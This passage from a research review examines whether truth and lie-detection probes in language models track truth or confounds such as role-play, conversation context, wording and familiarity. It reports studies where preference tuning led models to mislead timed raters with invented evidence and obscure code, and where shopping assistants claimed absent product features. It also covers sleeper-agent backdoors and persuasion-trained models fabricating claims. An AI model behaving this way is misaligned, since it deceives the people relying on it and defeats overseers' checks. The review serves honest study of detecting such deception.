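A probe can pass tests of this kind and still fail elsewhere. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored 1.000 on likelihood, 1.000 on persona belief and 0.990 on compliance, but only 0.171 under the shared prompt. None of the three properties, at least as tested, can explain that failure, so von Klinski and colleagues conclude that other confounds probably remain. One candidate is the point of view from which the model answers the question. If a model playing a flat-earther has just said that the Earth is round, it has lied from the character's point of view. Testing Nora's belief wouldn't reveal this, because her prompt describes what she thinks but leaves the model free to disagree with her.

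### Correct answers and answers the model believes

In von Klinski and colleagues' data, the model's beliefs always match the truth. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separated the two. Lu sampled eight answers to each question from four chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, then picked one correct and one incorrect answer per question. Each model judged whether its own answers were correct, and Lu kept the pairs where both judgements were confident. Lu took the activations from the end of each answer, before the model saw the request for a judgement.

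Suppose correctness adds a vector a to the activation and an error subtracts it, while the model's approval adds b and its disapproval subtracts it. A probe trained on correct, approved answers and incorrect, disapproved ones then points along a + b. Its scores for the cases where the two disagree are

correct but disapproved: (a + b) · (a − b) = |a|² − |b|²

incorrect but approved: (a + b) · (b − a) = |b|² − |a|²

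If the approval vector b is longer than the correctness vector a, the probe ranks approved false statements above disapproved true ones, even if it does well when correctness and approval agree. For the same reason, a probe trained on affirmative statements fails on negated ones.

Beyond the early layers, Lu's probes usually ranked approved errors higher. Even a simple difference of means between all correct and all incorrect answers followed the model's judgement in all eight comparisons when Lu moved it between maths problems and questions about film actors. Lu also estimated separate directions for correctness and approval. The approval direction transferred to the other subject in every model, but the correctness direction always scored below chance on cases where the two conflicted.

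These conflicts come from a selected set of questions, so the results don't show how often a correctness probe would mislead in ordinary use. When a model confidently rejects a correct answer, it may also have no internal representation that marks the answer as correct. A signal that follows the model's own judgement may be what is needed to catch lies, but it can't catch a popular error that the model has accepted.

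### Errors that resemble remembered facts

A model may accept an error because the words in it often occur together. In an example from *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a model might complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", a city strongly associated with him, although he was born in Honolulu. If asked where an obscure person was born, it might answer "Portland" without any such association between the person and the city.

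To separate the two kinds of error, Cheang and colleagues prevented later tokens from using the person's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They classed an error as associated if it depended on the name more than the average correct answer did. Detectors for Llama-3-8B separated the other errors from correct answers with AUROCs of about 0.86 to 0.93, compared with 0.48 to 0.69 for associated errors. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the detectors mainly respond to whether the model is recalling something, not to whether it is right.

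A single overall score can hide this weakness, because it averages over all the errors. In Llama's data, 1,406 of the 8,787 errors were associated, or 16 per cent. If a detector had an AUROC of 0.60 on those and 0.90 on the rest, its overall AUROC would be

0.16 × 0.60 + 0.84 × 0.90 ≈ 0.85

This would look respectable, even though the detector did little better than guessing on associated errors. Those errors were also more common for popular subjects, making up 14 per cent of answers about the most-viewed subjects on Wikipedia but only 1 per cent of answers about the least-viewed. Readers may also be inclined to believe these errors, which are plausible and concern familiar people and places.

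Some of this result follows from the definition of associated errors, since Cheang and colleagues selected them for resembling correct recall in one internal respect. But they did not use the activations at the name or the last token to sort the errors, and disrupting those activations also affected associated errors and correct answers in much the same way.

### Wording and familiarity

In natural text, truth is correlated with style, topic and how often things appear, so confounds can arise without any deception or role-play. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* uses an artificial world partly for this reason.

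Namjoo and colleagues applied their six wording features to 13 other benchmarks besides TruthfulQA. On MedHallu, which pairs medical conclusions with invented ones, the features alone gave an AUROC of 0.821, and length accounted for only part of that. On BoolQ and PIQA, the features performed close to chance, at 0.525 and 0.509. Such flaws also spread when researchers reuse data. HaluBench takes 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples directly from HaluEval, where true answers are much shorter than false ones.

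The cleaning procedure for TruthfulQA repeatedly removed the pair that contributed most to the difference in style between true and false answers, then put back any pairs that did no harm. This left 476 of the 790 pairs and cut the AUROC of the wording features from 0.715 to 0.528. A classifier trained on Llama-3.2-3B's representations of the cleaned pairs picked the true answer more often when the usual styles were reversed. The smaller training set doesn't explain this improvement, because training on random sets of 476 pairs left accuracy at 24 per cent, about the same as before cleaning.

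Cleaning the training set did not help on 131 new pairs from a language model instructed to write naturally and not to adjust length, negation or hedging. On these pairs, the same classifier was right 63 per cent of the time after training on the full set and 61 per cent after training on the cleaned one. Removing the wording cue prevented some errors but did not produce a strong truth detector.

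Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested whether the truth signal itself depends on familiar wording. They took true and false statements and added typing errors or stray punctuation, translated them into French and Spanish, or rearranged them to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*. They then trained new probes on the altered statements, so a low score could not be blamed on a probe that had only seen the original wording. To measure how unfamiliar the text was, they used perplexity:

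perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log P(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens) )

A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions for each token were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes on simple statements started with AUROCs of at least 0.96, and the scores fell as perplexity rose. This drop occurred across four model families. It occurred even on questions the model had answered correctly in their original form, so a lack of knowledge can't be the whole explanation.

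Two of the alterations did not fit the pattern. Translation lowered the probes' scores substantially without raising perplexity, although machine translation may have introduced errors. Negation barely affected one type of probe, a small neural network, which suggests that the earlier failures on negated statements came from the trained probes rather than a lack of information in the activations.

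Familiarity is a confound even for a probe that responds to truth. A probe that gives surprising truths low scores may be responding to credibility, or the truth signal may be weaker for unfamiliar sentences.

### The same words, true from one model and false from another

The strictest control for wording is to keep the text the same and change whether it is true. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) did this with two models, each trained to pursue a hidden goal. Both models denied having one particular goal, but only one of them was lying. With the models' reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure. A probe separated the activations for the true and false denials with an AUROC of 0.995.

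The probe was a small transformer that reads many layers and tokens, trained on about 153,000 transcripts. The researchers balanced the labels exactly and controlled for length and the number of messages. For much of the data, they took an existing conversation and added a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" The original answer could be true or false, and so could the reply about it, which gives four combinations:

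| Original answer | Reply "Yes" | Reply "No" |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | False |
| False | False | True |

Neither the original answer nor the word "Yes" is enough to predict whether the reply is true. The probe has to combine them.

This result is more encouraging than earlier work on the same kind of model. Cooney and colleagues found that the balanced accuracy of their "Did you lie?" probe, where guessing scores 0.5, fell from 0.81 on lies that models were prompted to tell to 0.65 on lies they were trained to tell. They also point out that the labels for trained models can be wrong. A model trained to say that the sky is green might have come to believe it, or might have learned the reply as a reflex, and neither would be a lie. They therefore checked the model's written reasoning for the hidden belief.

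Even with matched denials, a model trained to pursue a goal may respond strongly to any mention of it, and the probe could be detecting that response instead of the lie. Having both models also say they have the goal would help, because that statement would be true for the trained model and false for the other, the reverse of the denials.

### Checking a claimed truth probe

1. List the properties that could agree with truth in the training data, such as the prompt, obedience, likelihood and the model's own judgement, and count how often each does. If one always agrees, held-out examples from the same source can't rule it out.
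2. Test all four combinations of truth and each competing property. A test that only sets them against each other can reward a probe for following the competing property backwards.
3. If the AUROC is well below 0.5, find out which other label the probe is following before concluding that the model has lost or hidden the truth.
4. When comparing prompts or stages of training, report a frozen probe alongside newly trained ones.
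5. Train a simple classifier on length, negation and hedging, without the question. If it does well, match the true and false statements for style and train the probe again.
6. Report separate scores for plausible errors and random ones, since a good average may come mostly from the random ones.
7. Ask the model about each fact in several neutral ways. Where its answers are wrong, decide whether the probe is supposed to detect what is true or what the model believes.

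## Truth signals under role-play and over long conversations

A language model playing Charles Darwin may say that light waves travel through the luminiferous aether, a substance physicists long ago stopped believing in. Darwin would have accepted this false claim, but the model's ordinary assistant persona would reject it. A probe applied to the model at that moment could track either whether the claim is true or whether the character would believe it. Von Klinski and colleagues showed that many lie detectors fail when a model plays characters like this, but those failures had several possible causes. Varying what the character would believe while keeping truth fixed is a more direct test.

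### Falsehoods the character would have believed

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black) compares two kinds of false statement. "Era-believed" statements, such as one about the aether, are false today, but the character would probably have endorsed them. "Era-false" statements are ones the character would have known were false. A language model wrote 120 statements of each kind for each of 15 characters, including Darwin, Marie Curie and a generic Victorian spiritualist. Half of each set of 120 covered the character's own field, and half covered general knowledge of the time.

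They put Llama 3.3 70B into character in four ways:

- *System prompt:* a description of the character's identity, era, way of speaking and limits of knowledge.
- *Examples in context:* up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life, which never give the name.
- *Persona fine-tuning:* further training on 300 answers written in character.
- *Character training:* a longer procedure that trains the model to prefer in-character answers to its own, then trains it on the character's descriptions of itself.

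For comparison, they also studied emergent misalignment, in which narrow training, here on bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects.

Training can shift all of a probe's scores and even rotate the truth direction. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore fitted a new probe to each fine-tuned model and put its scores on a common scale:

calibrated score = (score − F) / (T − F)

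F and T are the probe's average scores for ordinary false and true statements in that model, so a calibrated score of 0 matches a typical falsehood and 1 matches a typical truth. Suppose F is −2, T is 2 and a statement about the aether scores −1, which is 0.25 on the calibrated scale. If training raises all three scores by 1, the calibrated score is still 0.25 and the lift is zero. A positive lift means the statement has moved towards the typical truth on the calibrated scale.

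They also tested behaviour. They made the model assert a false claim, then either challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree" or asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Training | Lift | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
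| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After persona fine-tuning, the model gave in-character answers to 98 per cent of questions about its identity, yet the truth signal for the character's mistaken beliefs hardly changed. The model usually dropped those beliefs when challenged, often while staying in character. When challenged on statements that were both true and accepted in the character's era, it defended 64.9 per cent of them, so it wasn't giving way to every challenge.

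The three lifts are less comparable than they look. The figure for emergent misalignment comes from statements that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible, while the lift for ordinary factual falsehoods was only 0.01. The misaligned model also defended false claims of every kind, including ordinary factual ones, so some of its behaviour looks like a general tendency to hold its position.

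The figure for character training is the rise for era-believed statements minus the rise for era-false ones, measured at layer 30. At that layer, a probe trained on plain text did no better than chance on statements in chat format. Layer 56 is a safer choice because the probe did work on chat text there. The difference at layer 56 was 0.201 with a retrained probe, 0.04 with the original probe, and 0.39 with the original direction on a recalibrated scale. All three are positive, so character training probably moves the truth signal, but the size of the shift depends heavily on whether the probe is refitted.

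With only a system prompt, the probe's raw scores fell for every category of statement, including true ones, but for all 15 characters they fell less for era-believed statements than for era-false ones. Examples in context also produced a gap between these two categories, even when the examples were about other characters. At layer 30, the gap was 0.88 with 32 facts about the right character and 0.67 with facts about the other characters, so a generally historical setting may account for much of the effect. In the smaller Qwen 3 8B, only facts about the right character produced a gap.

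### A direction for "believed in that era"

The result most relevant to credibility is in an appendix to the same study, where Sturgeon and colleagues trained a linear probe to distinguish era-believed statements from era-false ones with 95.2 per cent accuracy. Both groups are false today, so the probe could not have relied on truth. Its cosine similarity with the truth probe was −0.003, smaller in magnitude than the 0.023 expected from two random directions.

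The truth probe's own scores are better evidence of separation than the cosine:

| Statements | Average truth-probe score |
|---|---|
| True, and accepted in the era | +0.41 |
| False, but believed in the era | −1.10 |
| False, and rejected in the era | −0.97 |

The probe clearly separates the first two rows, which differ in truth but not in whether contemporaries would have agreed. It scores the last two almost the same, and they differ only in that agreement. A probe that measured past acceptance would have scored the second row close to the first. This one scored falsehoods people once believed slightly lower than those they would have rejected.

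This study provides some of the best evidence that truth and one form of believability are separate inside a model. It covers two of the tests a full experiment would need, decoding truth among accepted statements and acceptance among falsehoods. Nobody trained a probe for acceptance among truths, but the study included truths that people of the character's era would have rejected, such as germ theory for a character living before the 1850s. The truth probe scored these 0.24 lower than truths people of the era accepted, but the difference was not statistically significant across the 15 characters.

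The direction may also represent something narrower than believability. The judgments about what Darwin's contemporaries would have accepted came from a language model, and no readers rated the statements. Many of the claims would not convince a reader now. For example, anyone who has heard of the aether has probably heard that it doesn't exist. A model could represent "people used to think this" separately from truth and still fail to distinguish truth from what sounds convincing today.

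The two lists also differ in content. The instructions for era-believed statements specified superseded theories, such as phlogiston and miasma, while those for era-false statements specified invented historical events and plain factual errors. A probe could do well by recognising the vocabulary of famous abandoned theories. Sturgeon and colleagues themselves call the direction an "era-topic" direction when they check whether it explains the effect of character training. Removing it left 61 per cent of that effect in Llama and 78 per cent in Qwen, so the direction explains less than half of the effect in each model.

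### Conversations that reverse a factuality reading

The persona study found small changes after a system prompt. Much larger ones appear in Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They gave the chat model Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions, supplied each possible answer in turn, and read the activation at the word "Yes" or "No". A linear probe learned to tell correct answers from wrong ones. They summarised its performance as a margin:

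margin = Σ [score of the correct answer − score of the wrong answer]

If the correct answer to a question scores 2 and the wrong one −1, the question adds 3 to the margin. If a conversation lowers both scores by 4, the question still adds 3. If the two answers swap scores, it adds −3. A negative margin therefore means the probe ranks wrong answers above correct ones, which an equal drop in both scores can't cause.

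They first told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should give the opposite of every real answer. After a few examples the margin turned negative, even for basic science questions. The probe might have been tracking which answer the model was supposed to give, so they retrained it with opposite-day examples included, labelled by what was factually true. All the results below use the retrained probe.

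They then replayed two conversations as if Gemma had taken part in them. One was a published exchange about whether a model is conscious. In the other, the model begins by describing the spiritual power of chakras and ends by describing itself as a god. The margin for general questions stayed roughly the same throughout both conversations, but the margin for questions about the topic of the conversation became negative. The model's own answers changed in a similar way:

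| Questions | Correct with no conversation | Correct after the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% in both |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% |
| Chakras | 77.8% | 0% |

The chakra results are easier to interpret than those for questions about subjective experience. "No" is labeled as the correct answer to "Do you experience qualia?" in this dataset, but some philosophers would call that an open question.

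Gemma had written neither conversation, so Lampinen and colleagues reused the user's messages from the one about consciousness and had Gemma generate the replies. The reversal was similar. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma also showed a similar reversal, but the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change.

The content alone did not reverse the readings. They barely moved after a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the Sun. A story about a language model named Gemma becoming conscious moved them somewhat more, but much less than the conversation had. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the readings switched back and forth as the speaker changed.

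Other methods were no more stable. Contrast-consistent search often fell below chance after a conversation, even on general facts. Lampinen and colleagues also found that the effect of steering could reverse. One direction made the model answer "Yes" more often when there was no earlier conversation. After the chakra conversation, steering along that direction made the model answer "No" more often, but after the conversation about consciousness its effect was largely unchanged.

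### Has the model changed its mind?

Whether the reversal counts as a change of belief depends partly on the definition. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) defines a belief shift as a change in a model's stated belief or actions after it has accumulated context. By that definition, the chakra conversation caused a large belief shift.

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter standard, under which a model that deeply believes a claim should use it in loosely related tasks, maintain it when challenged, and represent it internally as it represents genuine knowledge. When system prompts tried to persuade Llama 3.3 70B of a false claim, such as that cakes bake at 450°F, the model used the claim in related tasks. But it often abandoned the claim in a debate, and its activations still distinguished the claim from genuine knowledge.

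Fine-tuning the model on thousands of invented documents that treated the claim as true often met all three standards, except when the claim was absurd. For example, a model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

Lampinen and colleagues' reversals do badly on the second standard. Any belief they reflect isn't very deep, because it switches with each speaker in an argument and weakens after one request for a review. For the review test, they added one exchange to the end of the chakra conversation, in which the user asked the model to review its replies and the model criticised them. The readings for questions about chakras then moved a good part of the way back.

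Training can produce changes that look more like belief. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-32B on documents that attributed different motives to people who use AI systems. They then tested each copy with a truth direction that had been fitted to the original model on statements about cities and Spanish words. In each copy, the account of users from its own training documents scored as truer than the rival accounts, and the result held when they negated the claims. But most users' motives aren't a settled fact, so this shift had less prior knowledge to overcome than a shift about chakras would.

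*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) compares a model that goes along with a false claim with one trained to treat it as knowledge. Sutradhar and Roger fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document preceded by its fact in a special tag. They then tested the model by putting a new false fact in the tag. After training on 10,000 facts, 86 per cent of the model's answers to simple questions relied on the new fact without mentioning the prompt, compared with 9 per cent of the original model's answers. When the original model went along with the fact, it usually cited the prompt as its source.

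Sutradhar and Roger examined the models with a Jacobian lens, which translates a middle-layer activation into the words it points towards. When the original model processed text that followed the false fact, words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the lens's output far more often than usual. In the trained model, they appeared no more often than for a true fact. The researchers fitted the lens to the original model, so it could miss a signal that training had moved. The trained model also held its position less firmly in arguments than models fine-tuned on one fact each. Still, the original model's result shows that a model can have internal signs that a claim is false while reading an answer that treats it as true.

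### Is the probe following the character?

Lampinen and colleagues think their readings reflect the role the model is currently playing. The strongest evidence is the scripted argument, where the readings change with the speaker while most of the text stays the same. The weak effect of stories is also consistent with this explanation, since the model only narrates them.

It is less clear why a character should reverse the readings in these conversations when a system prompt barely moved them in Sturgeon and colleagues' study. One possible reason is that Lampinen and colleagues supplied each answer as the model's own reply, while Sturgeon and colleagues put each statement in the user's turn, where it could be somebody else's opinion. Von Klinski and colleagues consider using the user's turn a limitation because it leaves open whether the model would make the statement itself. But Sturgeon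 and colleagues found much the same results when they scored the statements as the model's own words, so this difference can't be the whole explanation. A long conversation in which the model has already committed itself to a claim may also have a stronger effect than a description of a character.

Lampinen and colleagues' opposite-day examples may not separate what is true from what the speaker accepts as true. Someone playing opposite day still accepts the real answer and has to know it in order to reverse it. The facts and the speaker's view therefore agree on every training example, including the opposite-day ones, so the probe could have learned either. The two would differ for someone who sincerely preaches about chakras, because that person does not accept the real answer.

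Deceptive instructions raise a similar problem. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) told Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B to judge statements correctly or incorrectly, and trained probes to predict whether the model would answer "True" or "False". The probes worked under both instructions. Long and colleagues infer that the factual signal remains and later layers reverse the answer, though they say their probes can't prove this. Under the deceptive instruction, Llama's answers to simple affirmative statements matched the facts only 10 per cent of the time. For those statements, "the model will answer False" and "the statement is true" were almost the same label, so a successful probe could have been detecting either.

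The deceptive instruction changed Llama's internal features most between layers 10 and 16, while honest and neutral instructions produced nearly the same features. The instruction to deceive could have caused this change without altering the model's assessment of the statement.

### Is the probe outside its range?

A probe trained on short texts might also stop working in a long conversation. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, turned true and false statements into short conversations for two models with 8 billion parameters. Probes trained on the bare statements worked well when the conversation ended with the true or false claim, but very poorly when a little small talk followed it. Training on short conversations instead of bare statements didn't solve the problem.

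Irrelevant text before a claim can also change a probe's reading of it. Schouten and colleagues tested probes on science answers that followed supporting or contradicting premises in *Truth-value judgment in language models*. In the 2023 model Llama-2-7B, a logistic regression probe trained without premises gave answers an average probability of 0.50 on their own, 0.78 after supporting premises and 0.24 after contradicting ones. Those shifts are reasonable, but premises made of random characters moved the probe about as far as relevant ones did (a ratio of 1.04), and unrelated premises moved it nearly as far (0.90). Training with premises reduced these ratios to 0.52 and 0.58, which is still a large effect for text that has no bearing on the answer.

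Some of the sensitivity is genuine. When Schouten and colleagues pushed a premise towards "false" along the truth direction in Llama-2-13B, the probe's probability for a conclusion that followed from it fell by up to about ten percentage points. They also found that, in its later layers, the instruction-tuned version of OLMo-7B tended more than the base version to treat whatever the text had asserted as true, even when it would otherwise have treated the assertion as false. If newer chat models share this tendency, a long conversation full of confident claims about chakras would push the probe's readings in the direction that Lampinen and colleagues observed.

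Length and format alone can't explain those reversals, because the same probe still ranked answers to general questions correctly at the end of the same conversations. A probe that had stopped working should drift towards chance (a margin of zero) instead of becoming reliably wrong. The most likely explanation combines the other two ideas, with the probe detecting something like "true according to the current speaker", which matches the facts until the speaker departs from them.

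That leaves open whether the model still represents the factual answer somewhere else. Researchers could check by training a new probe on questions asked during conversations about chakras, with the answers labelled by whether they are factually correct, and testing it on conversations it hadn't seen. In Jayabahu's game with allies and rivals, a probe trained on both kinds of trial recovered a fact that the original probe had ranked backwards.

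Ichmoukhamedov and Martens found an easier partial remedy for monitoring conversations. They ended every conversation with the same sentence, which asked the model to consider whether the conversation contained truths or lies, and read the activation there. This greatly improved the probes' performance on lies earlier in the text. Ending with a request to count letters also helped, but less, so part of the benefit came from ending every text the same way.

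## How preference tuning makes wrong answers more convincing

Preference tuning changes a model's weights by training it to give answers that people prefer, whereas role-play and long conversations change what it asserts only while they are in its context. People sometimes prefer a wrong answer because they can't tell that it is wrong, so tuning can make a model better at producing wrong answers that people mistake for right ones.

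### Correctness, approval and the reward model

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three rewards:

- *Correctness* is what developers want. Establishing it can take several experts with no time limit, which costs too much for large-scale training.
- *Approval* is the verdict of one person with limited time.
- *The training reward* is the score from an automatic substitute for that person, usually a reward model trained on earlier verdicts.

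RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), a common form of preference tuning, optimises only the training reward. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, give the main part of its objective as the average of

r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here r is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, π is the probability the model being tuned gives that answer, and π₀ is the probability before this stage of training. The second term, weighted by β, penalises the model for drifting too far from where it started. The formula has no term for correctness or for a person's verdict. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from the same kind of human comparisons without a separate reward model.

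Suppose a model answers 100 questions about a long document and gets half of them right. A hurried rater approves 90 per cent of the right answers and 40 per cent of the wrong ones, but approves 70 per cent of wrong answers that include an impressive quotation. A reward model trained on these verdicts learns to give extra points for quotations, and it can't check whether they are genuine. Tuning then teaches the model to put a quotation in every answer:

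| | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50 | 50 |
| Correct answers approved | 45 | 45 |
| Wrong answers approved | 20 | 35 |
| All answers approved | 65 | 80 |
| Rater's mistakes | 25 | 40 |

Approval rises by 15 points while correctness stays flat. This happens only because the rater and the reward model share a weakness. If tuning had found a trick that only the reward model scored highly, such as repeating one phrase 20 times, the rater would have rejected the results.

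The rater in the example approves right answers more than twice as often as plain wrong ones, so a model that learned to answer better would also earn more reward. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) therefore goes too far in arguing that truth has no influence on this kind of training. Whether tuning improves the answers or only their presentation depends largely on which is easier for the model to learn.

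### An experiment with timed raters

Wen and colleagues tested this on two tasks with models from 2023 and 2024. In the first, LLaMA-2-7B chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. They tuned one version with a reward model trained on people's verdicts on such arguments, and another with a general reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. In the second task, DeepSeek-Coder-7B wrote programs. Student programmers in a pilot study had checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests each, so the researchers rewarded the model for programs that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark.

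The raters were 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it. None of the raters knew whether an output came from the tuned model.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
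| Raters' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three settings. With the task-specific reward, raters misjudged more than half of the tuned model's answers, which is worse than random guessing. The last row covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so it compares how convincing their wrong answers to the same questions were.

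The programmers spent slightly longer on the tuned model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. When Wen and colleagues trained models directly on correctness, accuracy improved, and the share of wrong outputs that raters approved rose much less than with the imperfect rewards.

The tuned question-answering model invented more plausible evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for its wrong answers. The tuned programming model wrote programs that were harder to read. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the benchmark's tests. The untuned model's program passed 58.3 per cent of the benchmark's tests, but its clear layout made the error easy to find.

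Training rewarded programs that passed simple tests, which are also the kind people write. Evaluators could therefore mistake incorrect programs for correct ones even if nothing inside the model distinguished a convincing program from a correct one.

### Stories cut short

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) found serious problems in the code for the question-answering experiments. During training, the code shortened the passages so much that GPT-4o judged 86 to 88 per cent of the questions unanswerable. The reward models never received the passages. The model therefore usually could not find the right answer and the reward model could not recognise it, so arguing more persuasively was almost the only way to get a higher reward.

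Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment with the general reward model. With roughly the original set-up, the training reward again rose while accuracy fell somewhat. They then gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Tuning then raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model and prompts, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the failure to improve, but the decline in accuracy also depended on the older model or its prompts.

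They didn't repeat the human ratings, and nobody appears to have checked whether a model that answers 72 per cent of questions correctly has still become more convincing on the other 28 per cent.

An earlier version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say they deliberately withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document, and that many training systems shorten their inputs. The first point describes some real supervision fairly well, but it doesn't justify hiding most of the passage from the model being trained, and the original paper mentions neither choice.

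The programming result is less exposed to these problems. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Even so, Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. They also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they object that the experiment gives little information about how strongly that incentive affects models in ordinary training. This objection seems right.

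### A probe that caught the backdoor but not the errors

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading programs from the model's activations. They adapted a probe that had worked on a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. The original probe's direction was the difference between the activations for two short texts, one in which an assistant answers "yes" when asked if it is a helpful AI and one in which it answers "no". This kind of probe had an AUROC of 0.993 on the sleeper agent, but even the best of many versions was little better than chance on errors that arose through RLHF.

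One possible reason is that the sleeper agent's flawed code always comes with a trigger. A probe can succeed by detecting the trigger, or the change of state it causes, without assessing the code, while ordinary errors have no such marker. The probe also learned from a question about being helpful, not from correct and incorrect programs, so another direction might still have separated them.

Another quite likely explanation is that the tuned model didn't internally represent its programs as wrong. Rewarding a model for passing two easy tests does little to train it to predict whether its program would pass the rest. In the question-answering experiments, the shortened passages usually made it impossible to determine whether an answer was correct. A detector of hidden knowledge has nothing to find in such cases. Researchers could separate these explanations by training a probe on programs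 that the benchmark's tests had already labelled, and prompting the model to judge whether each one is correct.

### When the model has the facts

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a case in which the model did have the relevant information. The title refers to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech made with indifference to its truth. Their models, based on Llama 2 and Llama 3, acted as shopping assistants. A customer wanted a feature, such as 5G support, but could see only the products' prices. The assistant's private data showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it lacked it, or left this unstated.

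Another language model classified what the assistant told the customer. These are the percentages of cases in which Llama-3-8B claimed that the feature was present, before and after tuning for immediate customer satisfaction:

| Assistant's data | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5 | 97.8 |
| Not stated | 20.9 | 84.5 |
| Feature absent | 11.8 | 67.9 |

Liang and colleagues summarised the link between data and claims with Cramér's V. For a table with three kinds of data, three kinds of claim (present, absent or uncertain) and n cases,

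V = √(χ² / 2n)

where χ² measures how far the counts depart from those expected if the claims had nothing to do with the data. V is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if the data fully determine the claim. It fell from 0.575 to 0.269.

The fall could mean that tuning had damaged the model's knowledge of the facts. To test this, Liang and colleagues asked a multiple-choice question about the feature and used the probability of the answer's first token to measure the model's degree of belief. After tuning, the model claimed that the feature was present much more often even when this probability was low. They conclude that tuning reduced the model's commitment to reporting the truth more than it confused the model about the truth. The last row of the table supports this conclusion, because the prompt contained the answer and the model still claimed the opposite in two thirds of cases. The middle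 row is weaker evidence, since the model had no fact to report.

They also defined a Bullshit Index:

BI = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between the estimated belief and the claim, coded 1 for true and 0 for false. An honest model has an r near 1 and a consistent liar an r near −1, so both score close to 0. A model whose claims ignore its beliefs scores close to 1. Tuning raised the index by 0.285.

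But a high index doesn't always mean indifference. If a salesman claims that every product has a feature unless he is almost certain it doesn't, his claims depend on his beliefs, but they vary so little that their correlation with his beliefs is low. The tuned model may be partly like this. It still described the feature as absent in 25.8 per cent of cases where it was absent, compared with 1.2 per cent of cases where it was present.

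The multiple-choice answer is also only a proxy for an internal state. It is another output of the same tuned model, and it may change with the tuning or the wording of the question. The model can also look up the fact in its prompt again when it answers. A correct answer therefore shows that the model can retrieve the fact when asked, but not that it represented the fact while recommending the product. Testing whether it did would require activations recorded during the recommendation, before and after tuning.

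Tuning for satisfaction also made the assistant palter more often, which means using true statements to create a false impression. The estimated harm of paltering to the customer nearly doubled. A probe that checks whether each sentence is true would not detect paltering.

### Recognising an error and avoiding it

The shopping assistant could usually find the truth when asked, but other kinds of training seem to weaken that ability. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters acted as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey, and another model played the juror. The reward was the rise in the juror's belief that the defendant should be convicted, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

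When the juror was hard to persuade, invented claims rose from about one per game to more than six over 100 training steps. Wei and colleagues then showed the prosecutor models some of these claims alongside the evidence and asked whether each was a true fact about the case. Models from later in training accepted more of the same false claims than earlier ones. They also made more mistakes when asked during the trial than when asked separately. So at least some of the inventions were probably unrecognised errors rather than lies.

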